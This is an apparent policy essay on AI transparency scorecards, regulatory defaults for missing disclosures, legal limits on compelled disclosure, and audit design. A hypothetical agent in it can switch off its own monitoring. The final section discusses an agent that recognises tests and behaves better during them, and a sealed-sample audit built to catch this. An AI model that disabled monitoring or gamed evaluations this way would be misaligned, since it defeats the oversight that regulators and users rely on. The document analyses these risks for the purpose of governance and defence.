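A scorecard may also reward disclosure very little, as the index's grades for safety frameworks show. These are the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. Of the four companies that had not published one, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, helped by their dedicated safety teams. xAI had published a framework with some useful analysis of threats but no clear decision-maker or oversight body, and it got a D, only 0.3 points above a D− on the index's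 numerical scale.

The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five of the nine replied. Completing the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company gets some credit for answering even if its answers are unflattering.

That credit may not make up for the criticism an answer attracts. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its external testing relative to its internal use of a model, and the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before such use begins, but it makes no such recommendation to the eight companies that disclosed nothing about the timing. OpenAI still shared the top grade for risk assessment, but a company deciding what to publish next year might notice that OpenAI's disclosure led to criticism.

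### Three ways to record a blank

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 45 fields for each of 30 AI agents, or 1,350 in total. The researchers entered "None found" if they could find no public information, "None" if they had confirmed that something did not exist, and "Not applicable" if the question did not fit the agent. Like the third verdict in Jeon's repaired release gate, "None found" keeps a missing answer from being mistaken for a negative one.

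No information was found for 227 fields. Most of these are in safety, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) are empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields.

An earlier count was 198, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, published in February 2026. In that version, agents that operate a web browser had the most missing safety information, at 64%, followed by agents for business software, at 63%. In the current version, business agents are missing 66% and browser agents 60%. A small revision changed which group looked worst, so a scorecard should record the date of each blank and keep old versions available.

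The companies also have not confirmed most of the blanks. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries but received substantive comments for only four of the 30 agents. According to the AI Agent Index website, the missing safety frameworks of Chinese developers may reflect how those companies document their work.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. It was also one of eight agents with known security incidents or concerns. Moonshot's agent had information in only one safety field and had no known security incidents or concerns. A customer who compared the two agents by known incidents would favor Moonshot's.

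### Benchmarks that companies choose to report

Companies publish more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. In the 2025 transparency index, 12 of the 13 developers published capability results, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests at release. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, nine had published scores on capability benchmarks and five had published results from internal safety tests.

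Selection can also distort the results that companies do publish. Suppose a model scores 90, 80, 70, 50 and 40 on five benchmarks, for an average of 66. If the developer publishes only the best three, the average rises to 80. Readers have no reason to doubt that figure unless they know about the other two tests. If they do, and know that each test is marked out of 100, they can work out that the true average is between 48 and 88.

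In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied selective disclosure on Chatbot Arena, a popular site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The study counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period leading up to Llama 4's release. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

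Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, with random variation giving their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release should gradually correct this, but the launch publicity will already have used the higher figure.

A leaderboard can limit selective reporting by publishing how many versions each company tested, along with their scores. Scorecard makers can choose the benchmarks in advance and leave a blank wherever a company has no result. Readers also need to know whether a model's training data included the test questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 developers adequately disclosed this.

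### Clinical trials that count missing patients as failures

Medical researchers have long had to decide how to count people who drop out of a study. Trials of stop-smoking treatments often assume that anyone who can't be reached is still smoking, and many HIV trials count a missing test result as a treatment failure.

Researchers include people who leave a trial in their results for much the same reason that scorecards count blanks as zero. People may leave because the treatment did not work or made them ill, so excluding them would make the treatment look better than it is.

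But the rule can create an effect where there is none. Suppose 100 people take a new drug and 100 take a placebo, and half of each group recovers, so the drug does nothing. Ten people in the drug group and 30 in the placebo group stop responding, for reasons unrelated to their recovery. The researchers would expect to record 45 recoveries in the drug group and 35 in the placebo group. If they count the missing people as failures, the drug appears to raise the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

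Bounds avoid this mistake. The recovery rate is between 45% and 55% in the drug group and between 35% and 65% in the placebo group, so the data do not show which group did better. A 2010 report by the US National Research Council advised researchers not to rely on simple rules for filling in missing results in a trial's main analysis unless they can justify the rules' assumptions.

The same bias can affect an AI scorecard. Suppose two companies each satisfy 50 of 100 indicators, but searchers find evidence for 90% of the indicators the first satisfies and only 70% of those the second satisfies. The companies then score 45 and 35. Language could easily cause such a gap, so the transparency index had a Chinese speaker search for documents from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

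A company may withhold information to improve its score, whereas patients rarely leave a trial to improve the trial's result. This is a reason to count blanks as zero in a ranking meant to encourage disclosure, but it does not justify using the same zeros in research on how safe AI companies are.

### An F for not answering

CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, asks thousands of companies about their effects on the climate, forests and water, largely on behalf of investors and corporate customers. It grades their answers from A to D−, and gives an F to companies that do not answer or that provide too little information to grade.

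Unlike the three scoring rules at the start of this section, this approach gives a company a better grade for admitting a failure than for hiding it. A company that answers fully but has done almost nothing about its emissions gets a grade in the D range, which is still better than an F.

CDP also explains that an F does not indicate a failure in environmental stewardship, but people who see only the letter may miss the explanation. An F usually means a failed test, and a company with low emissions that ignored the questionnaire gets the same F as a heavy polluter that also ignored it. A separate label such as "did not answer" would be clearer and could still appear at the bottom of the ranking.

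The threat of an F does not persuade every company to disclose. In 2022, about 18,700 companies disclosed through CDP, while more than 29,500 got an F. Many of the companies with an F presumably had no investor or customer who cared about the grade. An AI scorecard would have the same problem unless its readers acted on it, for example by refusing to buy from companies that did not answer.

### How to publish a score

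A scorecard should show how much a company has disclosed next to how well it did. For the company at the start of this section, that could be a single line: "45 satisfied, 15 failed, 40 undisclosed; possible range 45 to 85." If the company deletes its admissions of ten failures, readers will see the undisclosed count rise to 50.

Scorers should also use companies' past disclosures. If a company admitted ten failures last year and has since deleted the admissions without showing that it fixed anything, scorers can keep counting those failures and mark them "withdrawn". The range then stays at 45 to 85, so the company gains nothing by deleting the admissions.

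Bounds also show which comparisons the evidence supports:

| Company | Disclosed | Satisfied | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 | 45 to 85 |
| B | 90 | 50 | 50 to 60 |
| C | 95 | 88 | 88 to 93 |

C is better than A whatever A is hiding, because C's minimum is above A's maximum. A might be better or worse than B. If the scorecard has to rank them, it should use the minimum, which puts B ahead of A, and describe the ranking as "what companies have shown". A can move up by disclosing more of what it does well.

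Ranking by the minimum still gives company A no reason to admit a failure. The scorecard could break ties in favour of the company that has disclosed more, or require a certain level of disclosure for each grade. For example, if a B required disclosure on 80 indicators, a company that satisfied 75 and disclosed nothing about the rest would have to disclose at least five more to get a B, even if all five were failures.

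A scorecard could also give a fifth of a point for each admitted failure. Deleting its ten admissions would then lower the company's score from 48 to 46. This works for a transparency score but not for a safety score, because a company that admitted failing all 100 indicators would get 20 points for safety.

Bounds are less useful when a company discloses very little. If it discloses information on five of 100 indicators and satisfies four, its score could be anywhere from 4 to 99. The scorecard should then report how much the company disclosed and give no safety result. Bounds are also unnecessary for an indicator that only measures disclosure, since a blank there shows that the company did not disclose.

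Bounds are harder to calculate for an index graded by experts, like the Future of Life Institute's. The experts could instead add a short reason to each low grade, such as "F: no evidence found" or "F: evidence of poor practice". They already have to make this distinction when they read the evidence, so recording it would take little extra time.

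## Fair procedure and false declarations

A low rank on a scorecard may embarrass a company, but a regulator's adverse default can bring a fine or stop a product launch. Some silent companies never saw the request, and others do not have the answer. The procedure should let those companies put things right without giving extra time to companies that are hiding something.

### Eight steps before an adverse finding

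A regulator could proceed in this order:

1. It writes to every company it expects to hear from, naming the document it wants and the systems it believes the rule covers.
2. It supplies a short form that accepts "unknown" and "this rule does not cover us" as answers, with reasons.
3. It sets a deadline.
4. If the deadline passes, it warns a named person at the company and explains exactly what it will assume if nobody replies.
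5. It allows time to correct the omission, perhaps 30 days.
6. It offers a confidential channel for trade secrets and security details, so that secrecy is no excuse for silence.
7. It sends a draft decision with its evidence and reasons, considers the company's reply, and then decides.
8. An independent court or tribunal hears any appeal.

The amount of procedure should depend on the stakes. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed what a person stood to lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce the risk of a mistake, and the burden they would place on the government. On that reasoning, a regulator could record a document as missing after sending one letter, but it should go through all eight steps before halting a product.

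The EU's AI Act contains several of these steps. When the Commission formally requests information from a model provider, it must specify what it wants, explain why, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

California's SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in published documents if they describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. They can also amend an incident report as they learn more, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), written shortly before the bill passed. The attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty, so a court hears the developer before imposing one.

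Business groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct any violation without penalty, and objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". The final law has no correction period, but it ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation. The groups' objection is reasonable for clerical mistakes, but if the 60 days also applied to incident reports, a developer could take 75 days to file a report due in 15 without being penalized.

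### Two developers that miss the same deadline

Suppose a regulator requires a summary of safety tests for every model above a certain size by 1 March. A developer with 12 employees doesn't know that extra training has pushed its model over the limit. A large developer knows that it must file, but it found in testing that its new agent can switch off its own monitoring. It plans to release the agent on 20 March and would rather publish the results afterwards.

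| Date | Regulator | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Sends a notice and a form | The letter goes to a former employee | Receives the letter |
| 1 March | Records both summaries as missing | Files nothing | Files nothing |
| 8 March | Warns both that it will treat their models as high-risk after 7 April | Phones and learns that the rule covers it | Replies that its results are trade secrets |
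| 15 March | Offers the large developer a confidential channel | Files a two-page summary | Does not use the channel |
| 8 April | Sends the large developer a draft decision | Has nothing more to do | Argues that the form was unclear |
| 29 April | Issues its decision | Appears in the register as "filed late" | Receives a fine and a high-risk classification |

The correction period creates a problem because it includes 20 March. The regulator can solve this by freezing the situation as it stood on 1 March, so that the small developer can keep selling its existing model but the large one cannot release its new agent until it files. The freeze costs very little to a company that forgot to file, and it removes the incentive to release first and disclose later.

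If the large developer produces its tests on appeal and they show that the agent is less dangerous than the regulator assumed, the tribunal should lift the high-risk classification. The fine for not filing should stand, because it did not depend on the test results. The regulator also did not have to prove why the developer stayed silent, because it had made a clear request, removed the one stated obstacle and received no answer.

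### The right to remain silent

The right against self-incrimination limits adverse defaults less than it may seem to, because it mainly protects people facing punishment for a crime and gives companies much less protection.

| Who is silent | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A person on trial for a crime | *Griffin v. California* (1965): prosecutors may not tell the jury that silence suggests guilt | Directive 2016/343, Article 7: silence is not evidence of guilt |
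| A person in a civil or administrative case | *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976): a tribunal may count silence against the person, alongside other evidence | *DB v Consob* (2021): a person may refuse to give answers that could lead to a penalty of a criminal kind |
| A company | *Braswell v. United States* (1988): a company has no right against self-incrimination | *Orkem v Commission* (1989): a company must supply facts and documents but need not admit a breach |

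In Baxter, a prisoner said nothing at a disciplinary hearing. Officials had other evidence against him, and the Supreme Court stressed that they had not relied on silence alone. An AI regulator would likewise have a stronger case if it had evidence besides the blank form, such as a report from the company whose systems an agent had entered.

An American engineer who fears prosecution can refuse to answer questions, but the engineer's company can't rely on that refusal to avoid answering. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the company has to appoint somebody who can answer without that risk.

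In the EU, *Orkem* affects how a regulator should word its questions. In that cartel case, the court struck out questions that would have made the company admit taking part. The same limit presumably applies to AI, so the Commission can ask when an agent reached an outside system and demand the logs, but it cannot make the company say how it broke Article 55.

In *Consob*, Italy's financial regulator had fined a man €50,000 for declining to answer questions about possible insider dealing. The court held that he had a right to stay silent, but that this right does not excuse every failure to cooperate, such as refusing to attend a hearing. A regulator that can fine individual executives therefore needs a separate rule for them.

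None of these cases lets a prosecutor use an administrative default as proof of a crime. If the large developer faced criminal charges, the state would have to prove what the developer's agent could do.

### Whether the US government can make AI companies speak

Free-speech law may be a bigger obstacle in the United States. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to stop them from speaking. Courts use one of three tests, and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, explains these in relation to AI.

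The test most favourable to the government comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements. It allows the government to require statements of uncontroversial fact in a commercial setting, as long as the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. The middle test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires the law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and the government usually loses.

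The main AI case so far concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge considered the *Zauderer* test but leaned towards the stricter *Central Hudson* test (order extracted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), the judge also thought that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing".

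*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Legal experts worry that a broad ruling for xAI could also undo other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

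A climate case gives some idea of where the same court might draw the line. On 9 November 2026 it ruled on two California laws, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. For now, the state may require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It probably cannot make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, because a company would have to estimate these or collect them from others. It probably also cannot require reports on climate-related financial risk, because the court saw such reports as predictions and value judgements on a contested subject.

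By analogy, a regulator should be able to ask an AI company how much computing power it used, whether its safeguards block or only observe, and when an agent escaped. Questions about what customers do with a model would be legally riskier. A duty to assess catastrophic risk, or to argue in a safety case that a model is safe enough, looks uncomfortably like the duty to report climate risk. A court could still treat AI differently, since a developer's risk assessment concerns its own product and rests partly on tests. The climate ruling is also preliminary, so the companies and the state can still present their full cases.

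Two other Ninth Circuit rulings fit this pattern. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the court treated an Oregon law on drug prices as a regulation of commercial speech and overturned a First Amendment ruling that had favoured the industry. But in the other case, the court found that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content policies were probably unconstitutional, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024).

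An overseer can reduce the legal risk by asking for facts first and writing its own register entries. An entry such as "No risk assessment received" is the state's statement, so it does not force the company to express an opinion. A halt on sales is harder to defend on this ground because it requires the company to make a statement before it can sell.

### Warnings on everything

Even a lawful duty can produce declarations that nobody learns from. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business that doesn't warn risks a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty. A business that claims the exposure is too small to matter has to prove it. An unnecessary warning carries no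 comparable penalty.

Suppose testing a product costs 3, a warning label costs 0.1, and selling without either brings a 5% chance of losing 100 in a lawsuit. The label is by far the cheapest choice, even for a company that is almost sure its product is safe. If every company reasons this way and five products in 100 are dangerous, all 100 carry the warning. A shopper who sees the warning learns nothing about whether that product is dangerous, because the chance is still 5%.

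Guha, Lawrence and colleagues write in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that consumers often ignore these warnings, which they compare with cookie notices on European websites. California has since tightened the rules. Many products carried a short warning that named no chemical, but from 2028 new short warnings must name at least one.

Companies over-warn when admitting a risk has few consequences for them. An AI developer that only has to list possible dangers might therefore list all of them in every report, including "loss of control", and copy the list from model to model. If admitting a risk would delay a release, the developer is tempted to deny it. An overseer can make both harder by asking for details that could turn out to be wrong, such as which test the developer ran, on which version, and how often the agent got past its controls.

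### Declarations that nobody can check

Guha and colleagues examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could work for AI in the United States. They argue that a disclosure is most useful when readers can understand it, act on it and verify it. American nutrition labels are easy to understand but poorly verified. Federal agencies stopped randomly sampling food decades ago, and in 1994 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

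A form can also ask for something the company can't know. Federal guidelines tell developers to outline a project's potential impacts in advance, but Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably predict them. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure whether a person can understand a model's reasoning. If a company faces an adverse default for not answering such a question, it will probably write something vague. The form should therefore accept "unknown", and the default should apply only to questions that a competent company could answer.

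Even registration requires somebody to decide what to register. Before federal agencies had to list their own AI, about 30 Stanford students spent more than a year compiling such a list, because officials disagreed about what counted as AI. The border agency at first refused to classify its face-scanning system as AI, though its department later included the system in its inventory. Until then, a reader who trusted the inventory would have been falsely reassured. Registering models by how dangerous they are is even harder, because there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk and a model can gain abilities after its release.

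Auditing deals with the verification problem most directly. Guha and colleagues consider it effective but expensive, and stress that auditors must be independent. The expense matters most for small companies. Large federal agencies produced AI inventories more easily than small ones, and securities law already requires less of smaller companies. An AI regulator could audit every large developer, but give small developers a short form and audit only a few of them at random.

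These objections do not show that disclosure is useless, but they suggest that a regulator with a small staff should ask for a few facts it can check before it asks for long documents that it lacks the capacity to verify.

### What a false statement costs

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. For large developers, the maximum penalty for breaking these rules is the same as for failing to file, although the earlier comparison of penalties showed that lying should carry a higher penalty than silence.

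The EU has a similar problem. A model provider that gives the Commission misleading information faces the same maximum fine as one that gives none. For high-risk systems, the maximum for misleading a national authority is only 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, well below the maximum for breaching the main duties. A provider that has already breached one of those duties may therefore decide that a lie adds little to its risk. Both laws could fix this by setting a higher maximum for deliberate falsehoods.

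Under SB 53, a statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The exception should protect a developer that runs a thorough set of tests, reports that its agent never escaped, and later learns that the agent had found a new way out. A developer that made the same claim after running one test on an older version might have been sincere, but the claim would hardly have been reasonable.

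The exception is worth having, because without it lawyers would delete every specific claim that might later prove wrong and leave only statements like "We take safety seriously", which a court could not test. The drawback is that the evidence of what a developer knew is inside the company. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report violations, but legislators removed contractors from that protection, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Outside testers and auditors are among the people most likely to notice that a published claim doesn't match the results.

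### Making an honest description pay

A company can also mislead a regulator by misdescribing how people use its system. An AI agent might handle simple requests well and complicated ones badly. If an auditor tests it on the mix of requests that the company declares, the company can improve its result by overstating the share of simple ones. This is the first problem that *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) tries to solve.

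A hypothetical customer-service agent fails on 2% of simple requests and 12% of billing disputes. In real use, 60% of its tasks are simple requests and 40% are disputes, so it fails 6% of the time. The regulator certifies agents that fail less than 5% of the time. In the paper's version of this test, the auditor tests the agent on 400 tasks, and it passes if it fails 11 or fewer. In this example, the certificate is worth 100 to the company.

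The regulator later checks what the agent did and applies a *scoring rule*, a formula that penalises a declaration more the further it is from the truth. The rule squares the difference between the declared and actual shares of each type of task, adds up the squares and multiplies the total by a penalty weight. Declaring 100% simple requests when the actual share is 60% gives 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the penalty is 32 at a weight of 100.

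| Declared share of simple requests | Failure rate in the audit | Chance of a certificate | Average value to the company | Penalty at weight 100 | Penalty at weight 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (true) | 6% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 4% | 12% | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| 100% | 2% | 89% | 89 | 32 | 160 |

At a weight of 100, the boldest lie still leaves the company 57 ahead. At 500, the same lie loses it 71, so telling the truth is the best of the three options. The company could also make its declaration true by sending billing disputes to human staff, which would be good for its customers.

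The penalty in this table is simpler than the paper's, which scores each task separately. No single task can match a 60/40 mix, so under the paper's penalty even an honest company would owe something. In this example it would owe 240 at a weight of 500, for a certificate worth 100. A regulator should therefore charge only for the gap between the declaration and the truth.

No finite penalty removes the smallest exaggerations, because as a lie gets smaller, the gain from it usually shrinks more slowly than the penalty. But such small lies hide little extra failure. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, each with eight types of task. Among the deployments that failed too often to deserve a certificate, the average chance of getting one fell from 45.7% with no penalty to 0.2% when the penalty weight was ten times the certificate's value.

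An agent may also recognise a test and behave better during it. The paper proposes that the auditor choose a random sample of the agent's real tasks before it starts work and publish a *commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope containing the list. The agent can't tell which tasks will count, and anyone can check the list against the commitment to make sure the auditor didn't change it after seeing the results. In one calculation, an agent failed on 6% of its real tasks but recognised every ordinary test and cut its failures by 60% during tests. Its chance of wrongly getting a certificate was 74% with an ordinary audit and 0.2% with the sealed list.

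A company could also keep reapplying until it passes by chance. In a simulation of 24 applications in a row, some by agents exactly at the failure limit, repeating the same test led to at least one wrong certificate in 23% of cases. Making the test stricter each time cut this to 1%, but agents that deserved certificates then got them only 21% of the time.

All the paper's studies are synthetic, and none involved a real AI model or company. The penalty works only if someone outside the company, such as a cloud provider or an app store, can see how people use the system. The sealed audit needs an independent person to judge which tasks failed, because a company that judges its own results can defeat the audit.

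The scoring rule also can't be applied unless a company declares its mix of tasks. If it declares none, the regulator can test its agent on billing disputes alone. A company whose work was 90% simple requests would then have almost no chance of a certificate, compared with a 46% chance if it had declared its mix truthfully.
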